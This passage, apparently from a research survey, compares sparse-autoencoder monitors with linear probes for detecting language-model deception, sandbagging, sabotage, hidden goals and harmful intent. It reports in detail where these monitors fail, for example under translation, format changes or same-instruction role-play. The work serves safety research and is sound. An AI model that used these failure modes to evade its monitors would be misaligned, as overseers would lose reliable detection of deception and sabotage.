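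Nesting may also cost a monitor some narrow features. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider an input with k narrow properties from one family, such as several kinds of fruit. Each is the sum of a shared direction and a distinct part with squared length α². Coding them separately gives a perfect reconstruction at a price of λ for each active feature, or λk in total. Using only the shared direction costs λ for the one feature plus an error of α²k. The shared direction is therefore cheaper when

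λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

With α² = 0.5 and two properties, the threshold is 1. For a Matryoshka SAE that already has a feature for the shared direction, the same paper's rougher argument gives a threshold of α², which is 0.5 here. At a sparsity penalty of 0.75, a standard dictionary would therefore keep the two narrow features active, but a Matryoshka dictionary would not. A monitor for the whole family would still work with the Matryoshka dictionary, but a monitor that has to distinguish members of the family might not. In 30 synthetic settings, a direct comparison of losses matched the standard threshold to within 15%, and trained TopK SAEs came close to it in 12 of 16. Simulations also confirmed that the Matryoshka threshold is lower.

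Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, tested five SAE designs on synthetic activations with 16,384 known properties, many arranged in hierarchies. Matryoshka SAEs learned the best features despite reconstructing the activations relatively poorly, though some of their features never activated at low sparsity settings. Their average F1 peaked at about 0.88, while linear probes on the same raw activations reached 0.974. Every property was a linear direction, which is the case SAEs are designed for, so the remaining errors come from the SAEs and their training.

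## Do monitors on dictionary features match probes on raw activations?

In SynthSAEBench, linear probes on raw activations beat every dictionary, but those activations were synthetic. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so researchers train both kinds of monitor on the same labelled examples and compare how well they work. If dictionary features don't improve detection, a developer who builds several monitors on one dictionary gains only features that people can read and reuse, and adds a way for the monitors to fail together.

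### What the encoder discards

A code can't contain information that the activation lacks, because the encoder computes the code from the activation alone. But it can contain less. Suppose a developer trains a linear probe w on raw activations and then applies it to the SAE's reconstruction x̂. The score changes by exactly

(w·x + b) − (w·x̂ + b) = w·(x − x̂)

Only the part of the SAE's reconstruction error that lies along the probe's direction w changes the probe's score. For example, a deception probe that reads only the second number gives the activation (10, 1) a score of 1. If the SAE reconstructs the activation as (10, 0), the squared error is about 1% of the activation's squared length, but the score drops to 0. If the SAE reconstructs it as (5, 1), the squared error is 25 times as large, but the score is still 1.

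The share of variance explained, a standard measure of SAE quality, is a poor guide to what a monitor loses, especially when one direction dominates the activations. If that direction holds a share p of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is the reported unexplained share divided by 1 − p. In GPT-2, p is about 0.97, so an SAE reported to leave 0.4% of the variance unexplained misses roughly 13% of the variance outside that direction. Delisle and Tan found that this correction roughly doubles the unexplained share for the public Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries but barely changes it for the original Gemma Scope.

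Training a new probe on the code, the feature strengths zᵢ, can recover some of the loss. Since x̂ = c + Σ zᵢdᵢ, the old probe's score on the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the feature strengths, with weights w·dᵢ, plus a constant. A new probe can learn different weights and use features that correlate with the information the reconstruction lost. But a monitor that reads only the code cannot separate two answers with the same code, however much labelled data it is trained on.

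The code could still be easier to use than the activation. ReLU and TopK make the code a nonlinear function of the activation, so a weighted sum of features can separate cases that no linear probe on the activation can. A monitor that weights ten well-chosen features may also need fewer labelled examples than one that weights thousands of raw activation values. The information lost in encoding limits what a monitor on the code can achieve, but only experiments can show which kind of monitor does better in practice.

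When such a monitor does badly, the code may lack the information, the monitor's design may be too simple to use it, or training may have gone wrong. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, separate these causes for a controller that decides whether a model should help, ask for clarification or refuse. They compare the lowest average loss that any rule could reach from the controller's input with the lowest for a rule that knows all the recorded facts, a gap that better training can't close.

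In one of Li and Shen's examples, the controller sees only whether each of two SAE features is on, and both are off for two very different requests. One concerns an acknowledgment, an accessible meeting and a referral, and the other concerns fabricated supporting documents. Human ratings gave helping a loss of 0 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. A controller that could tell the requests apart would have an average loss of 0.05, but the best single response, refusing both, has a loss of 0.31. Li and Shen picked this pair as an illustration. On 96 cases from policy areas they had not used for training, the gap was 0.117 with one SAE and 0.108 with another, trained separately. These gaps don't measure how much the dictionary itself discards, because two on/off features are a much narrower input than a full code, and the raw activation may also lack some of the recorded facts.

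### A comparison on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence implies another, and recorded Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods on raw activations: logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe), logistic regression after reducing the number of dimensions, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

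They expected dictionary features to help most when the training data were poor, so they also tested four difficult conditions:

| Condition | What the team changed | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing (up to 1,024 training examples) | Slightly worse results |
| Scarce data | As few as 2 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
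| Wrong labels | Up to half the labels flipped | No average gain |
| Unfamiliar test data | Translated or altered texts, on 8 tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the first three rows, the team imitated a developer who tries every available method, keeps the one with the best AUROC on validation data, and measures it on test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. Under standard conditions, an SAE probe had the best validation AUROC for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test result. In the harder conditions, SAE probes were best on validation data for up to 40 tasks, but including them still did not improve the average test result.

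Kantamneni and colleagues call these sets of methods ensembles, but they select one method for each task and never combine the methods' scores, so their results can't show whether the two kinds of probe miss the same cases. If the probes miss different cases, a developer who acts on a flag from either one could catch more, even though choosing between them brings no gain.

Another of their experiments suggests that SAE monitors and raw probes can make different errors. It used CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, and an SAE feature that responds to ungrammatical text. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with about 25% of the labels. The team then trained a raw probe, a 128-feature probe and a monitor that used only the ungrammaticality feature, all with the original labels, and graded them against the majority judgments.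 All three were about equally accurate overall, but on the mislabelled sentences the single-feature monitor did best and the raw probe did considerably worse than either SAE monitor. The single-feature monitor must therefore have made more mistakes than the raw probe on correctly labelled sentences.

A likely reason is that the SAE learned the feature without labels, and a monitor on one feature has too few parameters to learn the labelling mistakes. Such a monitor might be a useful backup for probes trained on faulty labels. But this result comes from one feature on one dataset, and the corrected labels came from language models.

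In the tests on unfamiliar data, one feature's AUROC for detecting the phrase "living room" fell from 0.99 on English sentences to 0.64 after the team translated them into French. The feature didn't activate on the French phrase at all, and it responded more strongly to English than to any other language the team tried. People reading the examples that activated it most strongly would have had no reason to suspect this. If features for deception and bias were similarly tied to English, a change of language would weaken both monitors at once.

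### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared the two approaches on a task closer to oversight. The task was to detect whether a user wanted something harmful, even when the request contained a jailbreak (text meant to get around a model's refusals). The researchers hoped that a probe restricted to a few dictionary features would ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so work better on new jailbreaks.

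They trained the monitors on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, including four kinds of jailbreak, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including two new kinds. Some prompts only looked harmful, because they quoted a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as counting its words. They also trained the SAEs further on the model's own conversations, since the original SAEs had not been trained on any. This improved the SAE monitors, but they still did not match the probes on raw activations.

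On data like the training data, probes on a handful of SAE features were nearly perfect. On the new data they did worse, while linear probes on raw activations stayed nearly perfect. The team had expected the opposite. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did slightly worse than probes on raw activations, so the SAE had lost some relevant information. The reconstruction probes weren't restricted to a few features, so probe sparsity doesn't explain that small drop.

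The comparison slightly favoured the raw probes because the researchers had used SAE features to find and remove accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts. For example, only the harmless set contained questions. Without that cleaning, the raw probes might have learned these differences and done worse on new data. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar problem in a collection of human and AI-written texts, where the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. But they could also find it by looking at which tokens a raw probe responded to most.

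Researchers disagreed about what the result shows. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied that even a perfect dictionary might not give sparse probes an advantage. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, not whether SAEs find the model's concepts. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, answered that a small gap would not have worried him, but a large one suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. He also said his team disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved. The post calls the result disheartening but not enough reason to change direction without the other negative results on SAEs. He and his co-authors had also become unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new data.

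The raw probe was the better choice for a developer who needs a harmful-intent monitor now, whichever side is right. The disagreement matters for predicting whether better dictionaries would help. If the model has no single concept of harmful intent and the raw probe combines many weak signals, a monitor limited to a few features will have trouble detecting it even with an excellent dictionary.

Marks sees more promise in having people decide which features a classifier may use. In earlier work, he and others started with a classifier that guessed professions from biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the gender features by hand, without labelled data that separated gender from profession. With a shared dictionary, a developer could remove a misleading cue from every monitor in the same way. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words also worked well on that task. Another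 commenter doubts that developers would often be unable to collect data that separates the misleading cue from the target.

### When dictionary probes win

By contrast, *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), a study from OpenAI, found that SAE probes generally beat a linear probe on the raw activation at the last token. Tillman and Mossing trained a dictionary of about 512,000 features on GPT-4o and built detectors for harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Their main SAE probe took each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text (max-pooling) and then weighted about 1,000 features. It did not beat the linear probe on sentiment when there were few training examples. They recommend SAE probes when a developer has the resources to train a dictionary but not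 to run the model again for each check.

This comparison changes both the representation and the amount of text read, because the SAE probe reads the whole text and the raw probe reads one token. Max-pooling the raw activations made the raw probe worse, as expected if individual activations have no particular meaning. But a raw probe can instead learn how to weight tokens, which Kantamneni and colleagues tested on 60 of their datasets. Max-pooled SAE probes beat last-token raw probes on 19.6% of these datasets, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes that read only the last token. Once the raw probes could also learn to weight tokens, the SAE probes won on only 8.7%. Tillman and Mossing did not test such a raw probe, so part of the advantage they found may come from reading more tokens.

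To see whether the TopK cut-off loses useful information, they also tried the encoder's scores from before the cut-off. At a single token, a weighted sum of those scores is a linear probe on x. For sentiment, this version did about as well as the raw probe. With max-pooling, applying the cut-off made no difference, perhaps because a relevant feature has to pass it only once in the text.

SAE probes were again less reliable on unfamiliar data. Tillman and Mossing tested how the harassment and violence detectors handled a change of language and a change between chat and other text. In two of the four cases, SAE probes matched raw probes on the original data but did worse on the new data. In both, the probes had been trained only on English.

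Combining methods helped little. One of the study's other techniques adds a question to the text, such as whether the passage contains harassment, and then probes the activations. Using SAE features in that probe was not substantially better than the best single method. The researchers also trained a second classifier on the raw probe's score and the model's own yes-or-no answer, and it barely improved on the better of the two. Unlike the selection test, this experiment combined scores, but it did not test how much combining a raw probe with an SAE probe would help.

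### Which features carry over to new data?

A dictionary can contain the right feature even when a monitor built on it does poorly on new data. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a model can answer a question from the information it has. They selected features using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages, and tested them on other kinds of question.

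On SQuAD, the best features reached an accuracy of about 0.8 and linear probes about 0.9. On a similar set of questions, a few features matched the probe. Several features and the probe did well on equations with missing variables. On questions about the ages of celebrities and unknown people, some features worked fairly well while the probe did badly. The features did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions.

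For three of these test sets, Heindrich and colleagues later found good features in a dictionary for an earlier layer, but they had not selected those features when using the SQuAD examples. Combining more of the selected features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on new data. A deception monitor could fail in the same way if its labelled examples all involve one kind of lie, and retraining the dictionary would not fix that. Separate tests are needed to show how well deception probes carry over to other misconduct.

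Linear probes trained on different data samples had very similar directions. The best SAE features were only slightly similar to those probes, and even less similar to one another. This makes it plausible that a feature and a probe on raw activations would err on different cases, although similarity between directions is weak evidence about which cases a monitor will miss.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can encode the same request differently when its presentation changes. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, added irrelevant sentences or formatting to 1,000 prompts and measured the effect on 27 public SAEs for eight models. In every SAE, changes to the context or format shifted the features more than small edits to wording or punctuation did, and many features moved in the same direction each time.

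Mei and Ma then trained linear safety classifiers on the codes of two models and froze the classifiers. The classifiers judged some prompts correctly at first but repeatedly misjudged them after the format changed. For each prompt and type of change, the researchers picked up to 20 features that moved consistently. These accounted for 43% of the total size of the feature contributions to the score change in one model and 56% in the other. Monitors that give weight to the same features could therefore shift together. But the study didn't compare the classifiers with probes on raw activations, which may also change with the format, so it doesn't show that the dictionary causes the problem.

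In reply to the negative results, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that raw probes aren't a safe alternative either, because both linear probes and SAEs fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. When a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, the concepts' directions overlap, and a linear probe that separates the training combinations may not separate a new one. The paper proposes keeping the dictionary but replacing the trained encoder with a separate calculation for each activation, as Choi and colleagues do.

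### What a good benchmark score is worth

Developers often choose a dictionary by its benchmark scores, but a dictionary can score well while missing most of the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created synthetic activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. They gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and number of active features. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. The recovered features were almost all common ones, so monitors built on such dictionaries may miss rare misconduct. Real features are less independent than these synthetic ones, so the percentages may not carry over to language models.

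The same team compared SAEs on real activations with versions that they had prevented from learning properly. In one version, each decoder direction had to stay close to its random starting point. The resulting scores were close to those of fully trained SAEs:

| Test | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability (how well a written description predicts when a feature activates) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
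| Sparse probing (accuracy of a classifier on very few features) | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing (changing one fact without changing others) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The "random" features were still partly trained. Their directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, which still allows a cosine of 0.6 with some useful direction. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training could align these features with useful directions much better than chance. Freezing the decoder or the encoder completely reduced the variance explained to about 0.6.

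The version with a frozen encoder is the most informative for monitors. Its detection directions were random, and training adjusted only their thresholds and the decoder. Even so, at one sparsity level the best single feature for each concept reached an average probing accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing. Among about 74,000 features, some will match a concept by luck. A developer who searches a large dictionary for a deception feature may therefore find one that scores well only by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

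Chanin checked the tests in SAEBench. Running them five times on the same dictionary showed how large a difference between two single runs has to be before it means anything:

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing on 5 datasets, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
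| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

By this standard, a sparse probing gap like the one between 0.69 and 0.72 could be noise if it came from single runs of the five-dataset test. The 113-dataset version, which uses Kantamneni and colleagues' collection, was the most reliable test in the audit.

Two tests, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, failed outright. The first removes the features most important for one class and checks whether this degrades that class's probe more than the probes for related classes. The second trains a deliberately biased probe and checks whether removing the features behind the bias corrects it. At some settings, scores on both tests fell as an SAE was trained for longer. The second test also ranked a perfect synthetic dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. Developers of shared monitors need to know whether a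 change that affects one monitor will also affect the others, and these two tests come closest to measuring that.

Sparse probing tracked the true quality of synthetic dictionaries, but it stopped distinguishing between them early. With 16 features, accuracy on single concepts was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, while the average cosine between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Better reconstruction also doesn't necessarily make a better monitor. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training, the error on the remaining variance fell by up to 34%, but the accuracy of 20-feature probes, averaged over four tasks, changed by less than one percentage point in every model.

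A developer therefore has to test the monitors directly. Comparing them with raw probes trained on the same examples would show how much performance is lost by using the dictionary, and comparing the dictionary with one that has a frozen random encoder would show how much of a feature's score could be due to chance. None of these comparisons between SAE probes and raw probes identifies which bad cases each monitor misses, so the developer would have to measure that too.

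## Does a probe trained on one kind of misconduct detect another?

Probes on raw activations work well on cases that resemble their training examples. A developer can't collect examples of every kind of misconduct in advance, so a monitor's value depends partly on transfer, or how well a probe trained on one kind of data works on another. If a probe trained on simple lies also caught flattery, sabotage and hidden goals, a developer would need only a few monitors. In published tests, transfer ranges from almost perfect to no better than chance, and much of the difference comes from the training examples.

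### The 2025 strategic-deception probe

Many later studies start from the probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). They trained it on instruction pairs of the kind described earlier, in which simple true statements follow an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the training data might include "The blue whale is the" but not the words that make the sentence true or false. The probe therefore had to learn how the instruction affected the model.

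This probe did well on deception very different from its training data, including a model hiding its insider trading and a model deliberately doing badly on an evaluation (sandbagging). *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on a model with 70 billion parameters.

Later work weakened this result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported that the probe detected at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the experiment in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the published code that sets the threshold, and measured 73.2% after correcting it. Natarajan and colleagues used the same method on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and got an AUROC of only 0.518 on sandbagging and an average of 0.689 over ten sets of honest and deceptive answers. Their probe also flagged many harmless answers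 that contained fiction.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues tested transfer more systematically on Llama 3.3 70B. They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions ("A triangle has three sides"), facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and descriptions of ethical or unethical behaviour. The last kind had about 4,000 statements and the others about 1,200 each.

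They also built two sets of lies. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer, and used the cases where it kept its own as honest comparisons. For the other set, they instructed the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the user's expectation and counted as the lie.

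Probes trained on any of the five kinds of statement had an AUROC above 0.95 on their own kind and transferred well to the other four. They also worked on most of the deception tests from earlier research, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on both new sets of lies. In the other direction, a probe trained on the expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the plain statements, so it tended to rank true statements as more likely to be lies than false ones. This is understandable, because the lies in its training data were true statements.

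Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains together. It did about as well on each domain as the best probe trained on a single domain. They conclude that the model has some truth directions that work in every domain, some that work in several and some that work in only one. They call this the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis.

The covariance-weighted (Mahalanobis) cosine described earlier predicted how well a probe trained on one data set would work on another. It explained 98% of the variance in AUROC across pairs of data sets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A developer needs a probe for the target domain to calculate it, so it can't predict transfer to misconduct for which nobody has examples. But developers can use it to find out which of their existing monitors are interchangeable.

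In all three Llama models that Ying and colleagues compared, the angle between the probe directions for sycophantic lies and for plain truth was smaller in the base version than in the chat version. Qwen models showed a similar pattern. This fits the fall in AUROC described earlier. A developer who tests transfer on a base model may therefore overestimate how well the monitor will work after deployment.

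### Why failed transfer does not rule out a general direction

Researchers have sometimes taken failed transfer as evidence that a model has no general representation of truth. Ying and colleagues reject this inference because a general direction can exist without the probe finding it. A made-up example shows how. Suppose every lie shifts the activation by 2 along a direction that all lies share, and by 10 along a direction specific to that kind of lie. All these directions are at right angles. Honest answers average zero on each of them, and random variation has a standard deviation of 1. A probe that points from the average honest answer to the average lie then gives these AUROCs:

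| Direction the probe uses | Lies of kind A | Lies of kind B | Lies of kind C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from kind A | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Learned from kinds A and B together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| The shared direction alone | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The probe trained on kind A gives five times as much weight to A's direction as to the shared one. On lies of kind B, A's direction adds only noise, which nearly masks the shared signal. The shared direction would have worked fairly well on all three kinds, but the training data did not favor it.

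The table also shows why success after joint training is weak evidence that a probe will detect unfamiliar lies. The joint probe detects kinds A and B mainly by using the direction specific to each, so it is little better than before on kind C. Ying and colleagues likewise warn that new types of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector.

To look for both general and domain-specific directions in the real model, they trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process several times. The first direction they removed correctly classified 85% of cases for logical statements and 100% for insider trading, with the other domains in between. After removing the shared directions, they could still train an accurate probe for each domain, but it performed close to chance on the others. The model therefore has both general and domain-specific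 directions.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) found that a probe can miss a direction that transfers, even when its training data is sufficient to learn one. They trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on deception in role-play, and its AUROC was 0.706 on false reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then took the 100 directions in which the role-play activations varied most and used labelled test cases to choose about 15 of them, but still fitted the probe's weights on role-play alone. The AUROC rose to 0.929 for insider trading and 0.832 for sandbagging.

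A developer who has no labelled examples of the new misconduct can't choose directions this way. Yoo and Skapars also had a language model read examples for each direction and guess which directions would generalize. This method needed no test cases and raised the AUROC to 0.881 on insider trading, but only to 0.662 on sandbagging.

### Which training examples carry over?

Changing the subject of a lie seems to hurt a probe's accuracy less than changing how the model comes to lie. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer between subjects such as geography and science in a small Qwen model. But the lies all used the same prompt template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognize it.

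Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural probes on lies that system prompts had ordered four language models to tell. With the most training data and full access to the models' layers, the probes' average AUROC was 0.99 on lies of that type and 0.67 on other types. It was 0.49 for one model and 0.47 for another on a type in which a model under pressure from a harmful request picks an answer it would not normally give. Adding training examples kept improving detection of the original type but, on average, slightly worsened detection of the others, perhaps because the probes became more closely fitted to one way of lying.

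Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared cases where Llama 3.1 70B deceived when told to with cases where it deceived spontaneously, in scenarios that only gave it a reason to. A probe trained on the spontaneous cases had an AUROC of 0.999 on the instructed ones. The best probe trained on instructed cases reached 0.918 on the spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous cases.

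The gap was much larger when the probe also had to tell fabrication from omission. A probe trained on instructed cases correctly labelled only 16% of spontaneous fabrications. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe trained on it can easily detect the more obvious traces of instructed deception. The result comes from one model, and another language model labelled the spontaneous answers.

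Two probes were less accurate on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hold a secret belief, such as that the user is female, and to deny it. They checked the models' written reasoning for signs of the belief. They then measured the probes' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. It fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the trained models for the Goldowsky-Dill recipe, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for a probe that reads the model's answer to the question "Did you lie?" Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models, so part of the problem was that thresholds set on ordinary requests didn't suit these models.

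*Telling FIBS* reports much better transfer from more varied training data. Its probes were trained on 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, including lies told in games, lies told under pressure and false reports of what a tool had returned. On eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, the probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models and 0.63, 0.81 and 0.83 for the other three. However, comparing how likely the model was to answer "Yes" or "No" worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

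The same training data produced probes that detected sabotage by AI agents with an AUROC of up to 0.987, and results kept improving as more of the data was used, up to the full data set. This is the strongest evidence of transfer to a different kind of misconduct, but the method makes the transfer easier. After each of the agent's actions, the researchers added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". For an agent that has just sabotaged something, "No" is a lie, so the probe can detect the sabotage by detecting lying, which it was already trained to do.

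This approach works only if what the model writes conflicts with what it represents as true, a condition identified in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*. If a model rejects a job applicant out of bias but represents its judgement as fair, it could deny any bias without triggering the probe.

### One universal probe or several matched ones?

Natarajan and colleagues had traced 70.6% of the variance in AUROC to the wording of the training instructions, so they tried to improve the probes by changing that wording. They wrote instruction pairs for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and white lies, and others that reworded the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty. The best single probe, which they picked using separate validation data, raised the average AUROC over the ten data sets from 0.689 to 0.721. Picking the best specialized probe for each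 data set raised it to 0.797.

The larger gain is partly an artefact, because the researchers picked each specialized probe after seeing its results on the test data. With 16 probes to choose from, one will often do well by luck. To check for this, they split each data set in half and chose the best probe on one half. It was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated new examples of each kind of deception, and the matching probe beat the general one for 12 of the 16 kinds. Matching the probe to the kind of deception therefore helps, but developers can only do this if they know which kind to expect.

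Even the matched probes scored well below what is achievable from the activations. Probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained directly on examples from each data set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

The specialized probes were also less distinct than their names suggest. Six of them, for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies, gave scores that correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. Two other groups had average correlations of 0.53 and 0.59, and the probe for counterfeiting was in none of the groups. If six scores all correlate at 0.9, their average has 92% of the variance of a single score, compared with 17% if they were uncorrelated. Averaging six such probes therefore reduces random error only slightly more than using one.

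These correlations cover honest and deceptive answers together, so they don't show how often the six probes miss the same deceptive answer.

### Different probes with the same misleading cue

Probes can also share a weakness when different teams build them from different data. In the formatting test by von Klinski and colleagues, described earlier, seven of the eight published probes had AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39, so they tended to rate wrong answers that followed the instruction as more truthful than correct answers that broke it. The eighth reached 0.956 but ranked answers backwards in other tests. One of the seven was trained on almost 130,000 responses and was still misled by whether the answer followed the instruction.

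The same study tested the probes on role-play. Three language models answered factual questions as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a Ptolemaic astronomer. At first, each false answer followed an instruction to play the character, and each true answer followed an ordinary instruction. Most of the probes did well, but they could have been detecting the instruction. The researchers then put both answers after the instruction to play the character. On Llama 3.3 70B, some probes collapsed:

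| Training examples for the probe | AUROC with different instructions | AUROC with the same instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Statements after honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill recipe) | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Facts, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.980 | 0.976 |

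The team built the probe in the last row. In some of its training examples, the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer, so the probe can't rely on obedience as a sign of truth. It is still a simple linear probe, and the gain comes mainly from the examples. However, the researchers designed it with these tests in mind and expect other misleading cues to remain. On Gemma 4, for instance, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three tests for known cues but had an AUROC of 0.171 when both answers followed the same role-play instruction.

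The labels are also debatable. Von Klinski and colleagues count a role-played falsehood as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because the user receives the same false information either way. A developer who wants to detect only intent to mislead might prefer a monitor that ignores falsehoods told in character.

### Persona coordinates as a shared basis

If probes fail because they pick up accidental features of their training data, restricting what they can read might help. Mahadik and Skapars (2026) propose a restriction that several monitors could share in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* They had Llama 3.2 3B answer the same questions as different characters, some deceptive, such as a spin doctor, and some honest, such as a whistleblower. For sycophancy, the characters included a flatterer and a blunt adviser. They then averaged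 the activations over each character's answers to get one vector per character.

The researchers found the three directions in which the vectors differed most and trained probes using only the activations' positions along them (a probe basis with r = 3, in the terms used earlier). These probes transferred better than probes on the full activations between most pairs of data sets, and the gains were largest where transfer had been poor. Performance fell on some pairs, especially when the training and test cases came from the same data set. A basis built from deceptive and sycophantic characters together also improved transfer between the two behaviours in many cases.

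This is a reason to share a representation, since the shared basis acts as a filter and can make each monitor more reliable on unfamiliar cases. But the evidence comes from two small models, and some test sets are tiny, with as few as 22 examples.

Every monitor built on the basis depends on the same three numbers, so none can detect misconduct that leaves all three unchanged. Transfer scores don't measure this shared weakness. A deception monitor that gets better at detecting sycophancy by using the basis may also become more like the sycophancy monitor, and so less useful as an independent check on it.

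### Harmful help and legitimate work on the same subject

A monitor for dangerous requests must also transfer from obvious cases to cases where harmful and legitimate requests share a subject. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes on five language models to distinguish openly harmful requests from everyday ones, then tested them on 70 matched pairs. One request in a pair might ask for help deploying malware, and the other for help analysing it during an authorized investigation.

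The probes' AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999 on obvious cases but fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the matched pairs. The probes still scored the harmful request above the legitimate one in 83% to 93% of pairs, but scores varied so much between topics that no single threshold separated the two groups well. With the thresholds from the original data, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the 70 legitimate ones. The same thresholds blocked at most 1.2% of a standard set of 250 harmless requests, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

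Changing the type of classifier reduced false alarms but missed more harmful requests. Other types trained on the same obvious cases blocked at most 21% of the legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

Training on matched pairs solved most of the problem. In the three models Schwarz tested this way, the AUROC on held-out pairs rose to between 0.980 and 0.995, and it stayed above 0.93 on two other collections of pairs. The activations therefore contained the distinction, but the original examples had not required the probes to learn it. Classifiers that read only the words of the request lost even more accuracy on the matched pairs, falling from about 0.98 to about 0.55. One of them reached 0.955 when trained on matched examples. A text monitor trained on the same obvious cases could therefore have the same fault as the probes.

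### How a set of monitors can be both too narrow and too alike

The covariance-weighted cosine between two probes is the correlation between their scores, so it measures both how well one probe transfers to the cases the other was built for and how redundant the two are. When the correlation is high, one probe can replace the other but adds little independent evidence. If it is low, neither can replace the other, though they may complement each other.

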